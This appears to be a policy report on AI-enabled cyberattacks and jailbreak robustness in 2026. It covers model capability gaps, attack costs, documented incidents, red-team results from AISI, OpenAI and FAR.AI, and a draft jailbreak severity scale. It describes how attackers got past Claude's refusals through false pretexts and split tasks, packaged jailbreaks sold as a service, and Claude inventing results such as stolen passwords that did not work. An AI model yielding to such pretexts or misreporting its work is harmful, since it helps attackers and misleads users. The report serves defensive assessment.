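AISI made this estimate by finding the earlier closed model that each open-weight model matched. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 from June performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. On longer attacks in cyber ranges, it matched only Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025. AISI considers the range results weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than short tasks. AISI also made no special effort to maximize the open-weight models' performance, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

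Other estimates are similar. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also matched the model's cyber capabilities to those of Opus 4.6. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* describes work by Lyptus Research that put the gap at about 5.7 months. In October, Lee and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) used a combined index of cyber tests and found that GLM-5.3 was level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier.

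The December comparison between Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Mythos 5 fits the same range. Moonshot released the model in October and its weights in November, four to five months after Mythos 5. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi completed an attack on one small corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts, and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. These differences are much too small to show that Kimi is better, but the results make it hard to argue that Mythos 5 is far ahead.

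A lag in months also doesn't measure safeguards, and some open-weight models have very weak ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's cyber tasks, so AISI did not need to jailbreak it. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against Claude. Fasano and colleagues published this analysis for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but AISI's experience with other open-weight models is consistent with their finding.

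### What an attack costs

Aldasoro and colleagues estimated that a full attack chain would cost $5,000 to $10,000 with Claude Mythos Preview. Models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 would cost about a fifth as much, and the cheapest models, such as DeepSeek, as little as $50 to $100. These estimates assume that an attack uses about 100 million tokens at mid-2026 cloud prices. The range for Mythos Preview depends on how many of those tokens the model writes rather than reads, since written tokens cost more.

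AISI's measured costs are much lower, as the table shows.

| Source | Model | Cost | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aldasoro and colleagues, July 2026 | Mythos Preview | $5,000–10,000 | 100 million tokens (estimate) |
| Aldasoro and colleagues, July 2026 | DeepSeek | $50–100 | 100 million tokens (estimate) |
| AISI, July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About $85 | One range attempt using 100 million tokens |
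| AISI, July 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 | One range attempt using 100 million tokens |
| Martin, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About $42 | One successful range attack |

The BIS figures imply a cost of $1,000 to $2,000 for a model like Opus 4.8, while AISI paid about $85 for the same number of tokens with Opus 4.6. The difference is probably because an agent resends much of the same text to the model at every step, and AI companies charge far less for repeated text. If so, the BIS estimates are too high for this kind of attack.

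These figures can also understate the price of a successful attack, because they cover a single attempt and many attempts fail. The 100 million tokens match the limit AISI set for each attempt on a test range called The Last Ones, where the first version of Mythos Preview it tested succeeded 3 times in 10. At that rate, $5,000 to $10,000 per attempt becomes roughly $17,000 to $33,000 per success. The DeepSeek figure of $50 to $100 is even less informative, because it may pay only for a failed attack. AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far through the same range than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not a leading model.

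None of these figures includes the attacker's own time or the work of choosing a target and making money from the result. Still, a state or an established criminal group could easily afford even the highest estimate. Lower prices matter more for individuals and for anyone who wants to attack hundreds of targets.

### If a weaker model can do the same

Critics of strict safeguards argue that attackers don't need a jailbreak if they can get the same help from a model they can download. Lawfare published a version of this argument that called keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and urged governments to focus on better cybersecurity. Saxe similarly argued that GLM-5.2 was a greater emergency than Mythos because attackers could run it in private.

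The argument is sound when the weaker model does the job as well, and that model may also be cheaper. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $15.17 per task for Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2. In the same comparison between Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, it paid $12.50 and $0.28. An attacker can also run an open-weight model without a provider who could report them or close their account, so they have good reason to choose it for such tasks.

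But when a weaker model "can do the same", it has often done so only once. In July, Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts, while the two best closed models completed it in 6 and 7 of 10, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). An attacker could take over the network with any of the three models, but would succeed much less often with Kimi K3.

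How much this matters depends on whether the attacker can retry. Suppose Kimi K3 succeeds 10% of the time and each attempt is independent. Ten attempts then give it a 65% chance of at least one success, about the same as one attempt by the stronger models. When the attacker is working on their own computers, for example to develop an exploit, the difference is mostly the cost of the extra attempts. Against a live network, each failed attempt also gives the defenders a chance to notice. If an attacker tried 100 similar networks once each, at the same success rates they would break into about 10 with Kimi K3 and 65 with one of the stronger models.

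The time an attack takes can differ just as much. On Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra typically took less than a day, while GPT-6 Astra took almost two days. A security team that checks its alerts once a day would have a chance to stop the slower attack but might miss the faster one.

The comparison also depends on where the task ends. In tests by UK AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 scored 32% overall on ExploitBench, the test of known browser flaws, so it could get part of the way from a flaw to an exploit. But it did not reach the final stage, running its own code on the target, in any of the 41 tasks. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, reached it in an average of 20. Both Kimi K3 and the closed models can do the task if it is described as "working on browser exploits", but only the closed models produced a complete exploit.

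So the argument holds for work that open-weight models do reliably, which now includes much of what made Mythos Preview unusual in April. It fails for the newest closed models, since OpenAI's two Astra models solved Zero Energy and Kimi K3.1 Pro did not. A jailbreak that fully released the Astra models' capabilities would therefore give attackers something they can't yet download. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre thinks open-weight models will likely reach the level of today's best closed ones in 2027.

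## What has AI misuse looked like in real attacks?

The attackers that AI companies have caught mostly used weaker models than the ones that solved AISI's hardest range, but some still stole a great deal. Anthropic has published a detailed study of 832 accounts it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, a period that ended just before Mythos Preview's limited release.

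### A year of banned accounts

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) summarised what each account had done and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. The catalogue lists tactics, which are an attacker's aims at each stage, such as stealing passwords, and techniques, which are ways of achieving those aims. They recorded 13,873 actions covering 482 techniques and all 14 tactics. That is about 17 actions per account, and the median account used 16 different techniques, so an "action" seems to mean one technique used by one account, not one attack.

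Most of these people used Claude to prepare for attacks. About 67% got help writing malware and 65% got help disguising files or code. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) used it to move between computers inside a network they had entered. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group.

The risk score runs from 0 to 100 and adds up the threat the person poses, the model's contribution to the harm they asked for, and the actual or possible impact. Guru and colleagues add these parts instead of multiplying them so that, for example, working malware still counts when nobody has identified a victim. A high score therefore doesn't mean an attack succeeded.

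Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the share of accounts with medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Over the same period, attackers used Claude less for phishing and more for work inside a network, such as identifying its user accounts. The least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. This fits the idea that AI lets less skilled people attempt more, although a count of techniques doesn't show how well anyone carried them out.

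A rise from 33% to 56% is too large to be chance, unless the accounts divide very unevenly between the two periods. But the attackers may not account for all of it. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. The score also draws on Anthropic's safety classifiers, so a change in the classifiers could change the scores. Claude also improved during the year, so it could have given more help with the same request from the same person.

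The sample is also strongly biased, because it covers only misuse of Anthropic's models that the company caught, and only the accounts with enough detail to map. Someone who asked a few innocent-looking questions, or who ran an open-weight model at home, would not appear. The study is good evidence of how people misuse Claude, but it can't show what share of all attacks involve AI. Guru and colleagues also don't report how often these people got past a refusal, so we can't tell how many needed a jailbreak.

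### The espionage campaign of 2025

One attacker, a group that Anthropic believes is Chinese state-sponsored, got the maximum score of 100. Anthropic detected the group's campaign in September 2025. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

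The group used Claude Code to do an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, the model spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a vulnerability, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the next step. People still made the most important decisions, including which targets to attack and which data to take.

The attackers mostly relied on standard open-source security tools. They used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of the medium-risk accounts in the later study each used. They stood out because they built software around Claude that let it carry out one stage of the attack after another by itself. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, such as reporting stolen passwords that did not work, so the attackers had to check its results.

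This campaign did need a jailbreak, in the sense that the attackers had to get around Claude's training to refuse harmful requests. They lied to Claude about the purpose of the work and gave it tasks that each looked legitimate. The refusal training failed, but the attackers kept going for so long that Anthropic's monitoring eventually caught them.

Almost everything known about the campaign comes from Anthropic. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) notes that independent researchers disputed the account because Anthropic published no technical traces that others could look for in their own networks. Similar attacks have since left better evidence, which makes the broad story easier to believe.

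### Nine Mexican government agencies

Between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, an attacker breached nine Mexican government agencies and took more than 150 gigabytes of data. The Israeli security company Gambit Security investigated the case, and researchers recovered records from servers the attacker had controlled, so it is much better documented than the espionage campaign.

Crisanto and colleagues, summarising Gambit's findings, describe a single attacker, but Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* refers to a small group. Live Science reports that the stolen data included 195 million identities and tax records and 15.5 million vehicle records. Mexico has only about 130 million people, so the first figure probably includes duplicates, companies or people who have died.

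The attacker used Claude Code to help break into systems, gain greater privileges and map the networks, and used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to analyse the data that came back. That analysis then guided new Claude sessions. According to Check Point Research, the attacker sent 1,088 prompts over 34 sessions and the AI carried out 5,317 commands, about five per prompt.

Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) reported that the attacker wanted Claude to find vulnerabilities in government networks, write code to exploit them and automate the theft. Schneier's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government* excerpts the same news coverage, which says Claude warned the user about malicious intent but eventually complied. Crisanto and colleagues add that Claude repeatedly asked for evidence of authorisation and declined to make certain tools. The attacker found a way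 around it each time, so this attack also involved a jailbreak. The refusals still had some effect because they kept interrupting the work, though nobody has estimated how long they delayed it.

How much the AI added is less clear. The attacker breached several victims by hand, and ordinary security controls such as installing patches, changing passwords and separating parts of a network could have addressed many of the flaws. A skilled intruder could probably have entered many of these systems without AI. But one person would have struggled to make sense of data from hundreds of servers, which Crisanto and colleagues say would normally take a team of analysts. They also report that the attacker tailored exploits to unfamiliar systems in hours instead of days or weeks. An attempt to reach industrial systems failed, according to OODA Loop's *AI-Driven Cyberattack on Mexico Couldn’t Breach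 OT Systems* (2026).

Someone repeating this attack today might not need a jailbreak. Any Claude model the attacker used dated from February 2026 or earlier. By June, the open-weight GLM-5.2 roughly matched those models, at least on short tasks.

### Spies, extortionists, students and a hacktivist

Anthropic followed up in September with *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The company chose the most notable cases, so they are not typical of everyday misuse. The table shows four of them.

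| Attackers | Targets | Known results |
|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking spies, probably the state-linked group Midnight Blizzard | More than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe | Email from at least eight organisations; over 300,000 identity records from a North African authority |
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a data-theft and extortion group | Software companies, an airline and others | Over a terabyte from one technology provider; data on about 200 customers of another |
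| A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | About 50 organisations | Student records from an education company; citizen records from a government agency |
| One French-speaking hacktivist | 42 organisations, including political parties and media outlets | Internal access to at least 14; an estimated 12 to 26 gigabytes taken |

The ShinyHunters attacks were fast. One intrusion went from a single stolen login token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, the attackers collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. The Russian-speaking group used agents to check whether security products detected its malware and to rework the malware until they no longer did. This kind of automation makes learning to recognise an attacker's tools a much less useful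 way for defenders to slow the attacker down.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) described attackers who "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster" without gaining new offensive abilities from its models. That description still fits most of the cases in the table, which began with stolen passwords, phishing or unpatched systems, but not all of them. The hacktivist used Claude to develop an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in the website software WordPress, and the exploit worked on at least four sites. The Chinese-speaking group found several previously unknown vulnerabilities in a major security product, but confirmed them only in its own laboratory.

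The hacktivist also ran the whole campaign for a month on stolen API keys, which are codes that let a program use someone else's paid AI account. One of the ShinyHunters affiliates used a victim's key for about three weeks. The model still refuses what it would refuse the real owner, so a stolen key isn't a jailbreak, but it does weaken safeguards that depend on accounts. The attacker's requests blend in with the owner's, and a ban affects an innocent customer while the attacker switches to another key. Another criminal group attacked about 30 AI companies in four days in a failed attempt to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released.

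Anthropic doesn't say whether the attackers in these cyber cases needed jailbreaks. The attackers used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The company found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, and it links this to their stronger safeguards. The finding is encouraging but limited, because Fable 5 was public for less than three months of the period and Anthropic can report only the misuse it notices. Successful jailbreaks are the misuse it is most likely to miss.

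### Attacks that AI runs by itself

*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database, had collected 289 reported attacks with stated or suspected use of AI by mid-November. It rates the evidence as confirmed in 146. AI only assisted a person in 197 cases, worked semi-autonomously in 67 and ran the attack on its own in 25. The share of incidents in which AI did at least part of the attack work itself has risen quickly, from none of 27 in 2024 to 13 of 80 in 2025 and 79 of 177 in 2026. These are counts of published reports, so growing interest from journalists and security companies could explain some of the increase in the totals. It would explain less of the shift towards autonomy, although autonomous attacks may well be more likely to be reported.

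On November 16, Google announced what it considers the first fully automated AI cyberattack. Russian-speaking hackers ran it with a system that Google's researchers call exploit_agent, according to *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026). Anthropic had called the 2025 espionage campaign the first to run largely without human intervention, so the two claims differ in how much people had to do. Otto reports that such tools succeed on their own but leave a lot of evidence because they trade stealth for speed. This matches Irregular's tests, in which GPT-6 Astra was much worse at avoiding detection than at breaking in.

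Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) covers misuse of its own Gemini models and of other companies' tools. *AI hacking tool used in US aerospace sector intrusion, Google says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes an attack on a US aerospace target. It also describes Chinese and North Korean hackers who used AI to analyse stolen information and impersonate recruiters.

A tool called CyberStrikeAI has appeared in more than one investigation. In October, The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) covered an analysis of the tool by the security company TrendAI. In December, The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026) reported that Microsoft had since linked the tool to an intrusion at an internet provider. The attackers accessed subscriber records and planted backdoors on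 three servers within 13 minutes.

Government agencies have begun to treat this as a general threat. In December, the FBI warned that hackers were using AI agents to automate attacks on government, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches* reports a far more serious claim that suspected Chinese hackers used an AI-driven tool to enter US intelligence networks, including classified systems. This account is second-hand and needs stronger confirmation.

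A hacking tool of this kind is software built around a model. Its name and degree of autonomy don't show which model it used or whether that model had safeguards to bypass.

### When a jailbreak wasn't needed, or came with the product

Some attackers seem to have needed no jailbreak. Check Point Research describes Bissa Scanner, a criminal platform that searched the internet for websites with a known vulnerability and compromised more than 900 of them. Its operator used Claude to read the platform's code, fix problems and decide which stolen access was most valuable. The researchers who investigated the platform documented no jailbreak, though one may have been used. Much of this work is ordinary programming and sorting, and a model given only one part of it has little basis for refusing.

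Check Point Research describes EvilTokens, a phishing service that reads stolen email and drafts messages meant to trick companies into sending money. Its makers built a jailbreak into the platform, so customers never see it and need no knowledge of AI. One working jailbreak can therefore serve every buyer, and counting only the people who can find one would badly underestimate how many can benefit.

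The service mostly runs on open-weight Llama models and uses an OpenAI model only for translation. Check Point Research thinks the service's makers kept the riskiest writing away from OpenAI because the company monitors its models more closely. If so, OpenAI's safeguards deterred them from using its model for that writing but didn't stop the fraud.

For most known incidents, nobody outside the investigation can tell whether the attacker used a jailbreak. The *AI Hacking Incidents* database names no model for 170 of its 289 entries, and only 57 entries have reports from two or more independent publishers. Every operation documented in Check Point Research's spring digest came to light because the attackers made a mistake or an AI company's monitoring caught them, and none was revealed by the victims' own defences. Attackers who run an open-weight model on their own computers avoid that monitoring,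 so the public record probably exaggerates the share of AI-assisted attacks that depend on commercial models, and therefore the share that depend on jailbreaking them.

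## How well do safeguards hold against expert testers?

In red-teaming, experts try to defeat a model's safeguards and tell the developer what worked. This gives better evidence of how hard today's safeguards are to get past than records of real attacks, which rarely show whether the attacker needed a jailbreak. With enough time and good access, the experts have usually succeeded, although the best-protected models now withstand attacks that take less effort.

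### AISI's tests of OpenAI's models

AISI needed six hours of expert work to develop a universal jailbreak for the cyber safeguards of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied. It also worked in multi-turn agentic tasks, the kind of help OpenAI worries about most.

OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. AISI couldn't check whether the final version stopped the jailbreak, because the version OpenAI gave it had a configuration problem. OpenAI reports that the launch version blocked all the verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks from its other external testing campaigns. Those were different jailbreaks found by different testers, so blocking them doesn't confirm that OpenAI fixed the one AISI found.

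The testing of GPT-5.6, released in July, was more thorough. Over several rounds, AISI reported jailbreaks and OpenAI improved the safeguards in response. AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, and they didn't seem to weaken its performance on public hacking benchmarks.

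OpenAI says that by launch it had "worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks" that AISI reported. AISI expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks. OpenAI makes a firmer claim about four private red-teaming organisations, which had access from June 3 and tested for more than a month. It says that before launch it mitigated everything they found.

OpenAI also searched for universal jailbreaks automatically, using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours (about 80 years) on one A100, a common AI chip. The best one it found was the jailbreak OpenAI tried on CyberGym, where the model solved 83% of the tasks with blocking off. With blocking on, the model solved 10% in OpenAI's first internal campaign and 0% after further changes.

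The drop from 83% to 10% shows how much protection the outer layers can add after a jailbreak has defeated the model's own refusals. The 0% is less informative because it applies only to one attack, which OpenAI had just studied and tried to stop. AISI expected further jailbreaks at launch, which suggests that the automated search had missed many.

These accounts of AISI's work come from OpenAI. There is little reason to doubt the main findings, since they reflect poorly on OpenAI, but the accounts omit how many rounds there were and how long each jailbreak took. If later rounds took AISI much longer than earlier ones, the repairs were making jailbreaks harder even though AISI always succeeded.

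### Hours of work as a measure

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has compared safeguards by how long its testers take to break them. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's red-teaming, Davies (2025) compared two models released six months apart. His team broke the first in about 10 minutes and needed more than seven hours for the second. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts the difference in expert effort at 40-fold. AISI had still jailbroken every model it had tried.

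The 10-minute and seven-hour figures aren't quite comparable. The team got past the first model's safeguards with a public attack it already knew, so the 10 minutes measure how long it took to apply an attack, not to invent one. The improvement is still real, since the known attack evidently wasn't enough to get past the second model's safeguards.

Progress in one area is also weak evidence of progress in others. Davies reported that jailbreaking one model took about five hours for a narrow set of biological requests and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. The time also varied between companies, from around 30 minutes to around five hours. He attributed most of the improvement to deliberate investment in safeguards, because more capable models were only slightly harder to jailbreak. In a public competition, differences in capability explained roughly a tenth of the differences in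 robustness.

OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 fit this explanation. When OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol without the full set of surrounding safeguards, the model resisted jailbreaks about as well as GPT-5.5, despite being much better at hacking. OpenAI put much of its new effort into those surrounding safeguards. It estimates that Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly 10 times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models, but this estimate doesn't measure how well they resist an expert.

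The main weakness of time as a measure is that it depends on the attacker as well as the model. Davies expects attacks to become more sophisticated as defences improve, and OpenAI notes that its regular testers build up knowledge from one launch to the next. Safeguards could therefore have improved between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 even though AISI reported six hours for the first and "hours" for the second. These times also leave out the testers' years of experience, and a beginner might make no progress in six hours.

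### FAR.AI's price for a jailbreak

FAR.AI, an AI research nonprofit in Berkeley, measures robustness in dollars. Its leaderboard, launched in July 2026, estimates how much an attacker using FAR.AI's software would spend to find a universal jailbreak. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that ran the same 1,500 candidate jailbreaks against four leading models. The software assembled 1,000 of them at random from a library of known methods, and an experienced red-teamer put together the other 500.

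They tested each candidate on requests from five areas: cyberattacks and biological, chemical, explosive, and radiological or nuclear weapons. To save money, they began with eight requests per area and dropped candidates that failed on more than half. They tested the rest on 24 new requests and then on the full set of 72. A candidate counted as universal if it succeeded on at least 54 of the 72 requests in at least one area.

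| Model | Random candidates that worked (of 1,000) | Expert's candidates that worked (of 500) | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

For cyber requests alone, the estimate for Grok 4.5 was $24. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), overstates the result when it says the $58 jailbreak extracted harmful information in every area. The technical report's definition requires success in just one area, and the jailbreaks that random search found tended to work in only one.

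Newer models were not always better protected. The biological jailbreaks that the expert found in Grok 4.3 no longer worked on Grok 4.5, but the newer model had as many jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more, in each of the other four areas, including cyber. The expert found none even in the previous models from Anthropic and OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The gap again seems to reflect how much each company invested, since Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest safeguards to more than a year of work on layered defences.

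### How FAR.AI gets from jailbreaks to dollars

When the search finds some jailbreaks, the cost of finding one is roughly the average number of candidates an attacker has to try, multiplied by the cost of trying each. On Grok 4.5, about one random candidate in 16 worked, so a cost of $58 per jailbreak implies a little under $4 per candidate. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, about one in 56 worked, at roughly $5 per candidate. FAR.AI's full method also corrects for redundant candidates.

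This doesn't work for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol because the search found no working jailbreaks. FAR.AI instead estimates a lower limit, based on how common working jailbreaks could be without the test finding any. Suppose 0.3% of random candidates worked. A test of 1,000 would still find none about 5% of the time, so the result can't confidently rule out a rate that low. An attacker facing that rate would need about 333 tries on average. The true rate could also be far lower, or zero, in which case the attacker would need far more tries or never succeed.

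The $14,000 limit therefore depends partly on the size of the test. If FAR.AI had tried twice as many random candidates and still found nothing, the figure would have roughly doubled without any change in the models.

Differences in safeguards also explain only part of the more than hundredfold spread in price. By my simplified calculation above, success rates alone would make the strongest models at least 21 times as expensive to break as Grok 4.5, but the published prices differ by a factor of about 240. Most of the remaining gap presumably arises because some models cost more to run, which makes each try more expensive. Timm and colleagues found that other ways of estimating the cost changed the dollar figures but not the ranking, so the ranking is more reliable than the prices.

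For the two weaker models, an experienced attacker would also pay much less than these prices. The expert hadn't tailored the candidates to any particular model, but they still worked 77% of the time on Grok 4.5 and 46% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. If each try cost the same as in the random search, a jailbreak would cost about $5 on Grok and $11 on Gemini, plus the expert's time.

The prices leave out the cost of building FAR.AI's software, so they understate what an attacker without it would have to spend. Timm and colleagues therefore use the figures to compare models, not to estimate what a particular attacker would pay.

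They also checked their automated grading against human judgements of 600 responses. In cyber, the graders missed 11% of the successful jailbreaks and wrongly counted fewer than 3% of the failures as successes, so the totals are more likely to be too low than too high. But the graders checked whether an answer was specific and relevant, not whether it was correct or gave an attacker anything new. The leaderboard therefore can't show whether a $24 jailbreak produced something dangerous or just detailed answers that add little to what a search engine provides.

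### Why the two sets of tests disagree

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, while AISI found them in every round of testing on GPT-5.6. Timing may partly explain the difference, since FAR.AI's results date from the week of July 13, after OpenAI had worked on the jailbreaks AISI reported. The methods also differed. FAR.AI prepared its attacks in advance and left out those that adapt to the model's responses, which it describes as powerful but often more complex and expensive. AISI's experts could change their approach as they went.

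OpenAI also gave AISI information that no ordinary attacker gets: the exact wording of the safety policy, the reasoning of the model that checks for violations, and the classifiers' labels for each message in real time. The private testers had similar access to that reasoning and the labels. An outsider usually learns only that a request failed, and each failed attempt may bring their account closer to a ban.

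The testers' extra access makes the safeguards look weaker than they would be against a typical attacker, but it's hard to say by how much. OpenAI doesn't report how long the same testers would have needed with an ordinary account. Comparing the results with FAR.AI's doesn't isolate the effect of access, because FAR.AI's attacks were weaker as well as less informed. OpenAI gave testers more access so that they would find more problems before launch. That is a sensible use of a few weeks of testing, but it makes the tests less useful for measuring how hard those problems are to find.

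Timing also limits FAR.AI's result for Fable 5, which doesn't show how the original version would have done. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, Anthropic released the model on June 9, the US government restricted it shortly afterwards over a cybersecurity jailbreak, and Anthropic restored it on July 1. FAR.AI therefore tested it after Anthropic had added a classifier to stop that jailbreak.

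At the end of June, Anthropic classed every reported jailbreak of Fable 5 as minor, so by its own account nobody had reported a universal one. That is consistent with FAR.AI's result. But the public had used the model only briefly before the restriction, so outsiders had little time to find a universal jailbreak, and anyone who found one might have kept it secret.

### The models of autumn 2026

AISI's Zero Energy results don't help here, because AISI switched off the cyber safeguards for those runs.

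Some figures are available for other kinds of misuse. Gray Swan, a company that runs red-teaming competitions, publishes safety test results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. In November tests, a single jailbreak attempt on chemical weapons had a 1.4% chance of succeeding against GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance against Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

Even a 1.4% success rate matters if an attacker can keep trying. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 50% chance of at least one success after about 50 tries on GPT-6.2 Astra and 12 on Gemini 4 Neon. In practice, the developer might ban the account before then, and one success might not be a universal jailbreak. These rates are also not a reliable guide to cyberattacks, because AISI found that a single model's protection can vary a lot from one area to another.

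### More time, and the next jailbreak

Testers with special access have an advantage over ordinary attackers, but they have much less time. They may work for six hours or, like the private testers of GPT-5.6, for over a month, while a criminal group or an intelligence service can work on a public model for as long as it remains available. Many people can also try at once, and only one has to succeed if that person shares or sells the jailbreak. A short test that finds no jailbreak is therefore weaker evidence of safety than one that finds a jailbreak is of danger.

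Repairs are hard to judge for a similar reason. A developer can rerun the reported jailbreak and confirm that it now fails, as OpenAI did when the success rate of its best automated attack fell to 0%. But showing that related jailbreaks also fail requires people to make new attempts to get around the repair. AISI made such attempts between rounds on GPT-5.6 and kept finding universal jailbreaks. For GPT-5.5, it couldn't even confirm that the original jailbreak had stopped working.

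Repairing jailbreaks one after another can still be worthwhile if it forces attackers to keep finding new ones. OpenAI has a rapid response team and planned to continue its automated search after launch, so a jailbreak that it discovers may not last long. Spending $14,000 on a jailbreak that works for a day makes little sense for most criminals, but the same jailbreak would be cheap if it worked for six months against hundreds of targets. Neither AISI's figures in hours nor FAR.AI's in dollars measure how long a jailbreak keeps working, and the developer can't start repairing one until it knows about it.

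## How can the severity of a jailbreak be scored?

A developer with many jailbreak reports needs to know which one to fix first. Hours of expert work and dollars of computing measure how hard a jailbreak is to find, but not how much damage it could do once someone has it. In July 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating severity, Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which runs from CJS-0 to CJS-4. Anthropic hopes developers and governments will use it to discuss a jailbreak's risk in the same terms.

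Anthropic first outlined four criteria for scoring a jailbreak's severity in the June 30 post announcing Fable 5's return. It was drafting them with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Project Glasswing partners. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard 0-to-10 score for software flaws, inspired the idea.

### The four axes

A grader scores the jailbreak on four axes. Capability gain and breadth describe what an attacker gets from it. Ease of weaponization and discoverability describe how quickly it could become a real-world problem.

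| Axis | What it measures | What scores low | What scores high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Scanners, public exploit tools or weaker AI models can do the same | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on | A single vulnerability | Many different targets or types of attack |
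| Ease of weaponization | How little effort and skill it takes to get from the known technique to a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | A single prompt, or success on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential | A technique that is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

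Capability gain has a top score of 4 and depends on the quality of the output as well as its subject. If a jailbroken model lists 200 suspected flaws in a program and only five are real, the score is lower under the draft, because the attacker still needs the skill to tell which flaws are real.

A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero for breadth. One that works on a whole type of flaw, such as SQL injection (slipping database commands into a web form), scores higher. Anthropic reasons that a broad technique lets an attacker hit many targets and is more likely to cover every step of a multi-step attack. FAR.AI's leaderboard treated universality as pass or fail, while CJS treats it as a matter of degree.

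The draft scores ease of weaponization from the point where the attacker already has the jailbreak technique, and covers how they got it under discoverability. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, describes a middle level of discoverability for techniques that testers could find with standard red-team effort.

### Why there are two kinds of skill

An attacker using a jailbreak may need to be skilled at hacking, at working with language models, or both. These skills often belong to different people. Someone who has written exploits for 20 years may be very bad at getting a model past its safeguards, and someone who is good at that may not know how to use the output.

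CJS therefore scores hacking skill under capability gain and skill with models under ease of weaponization. An elaborate jailbreak that takes dozens of retries but produces a working browser exploit would score high on capability gain and low on ease. A prompt that anyone can paste in but that releases only textbook explanations would score low on capability gain and high on ease. If one axis covered both kinds of skill, these two jailbreaks could get the same middling score even though they would help very different people.

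Skill with models is also the easier barrier to remove. A jailbreak that scores low for ease can become easy to use, with no change in what the model produces, once someone packages it for others, as the makers of the phishing service EvilTokens did.

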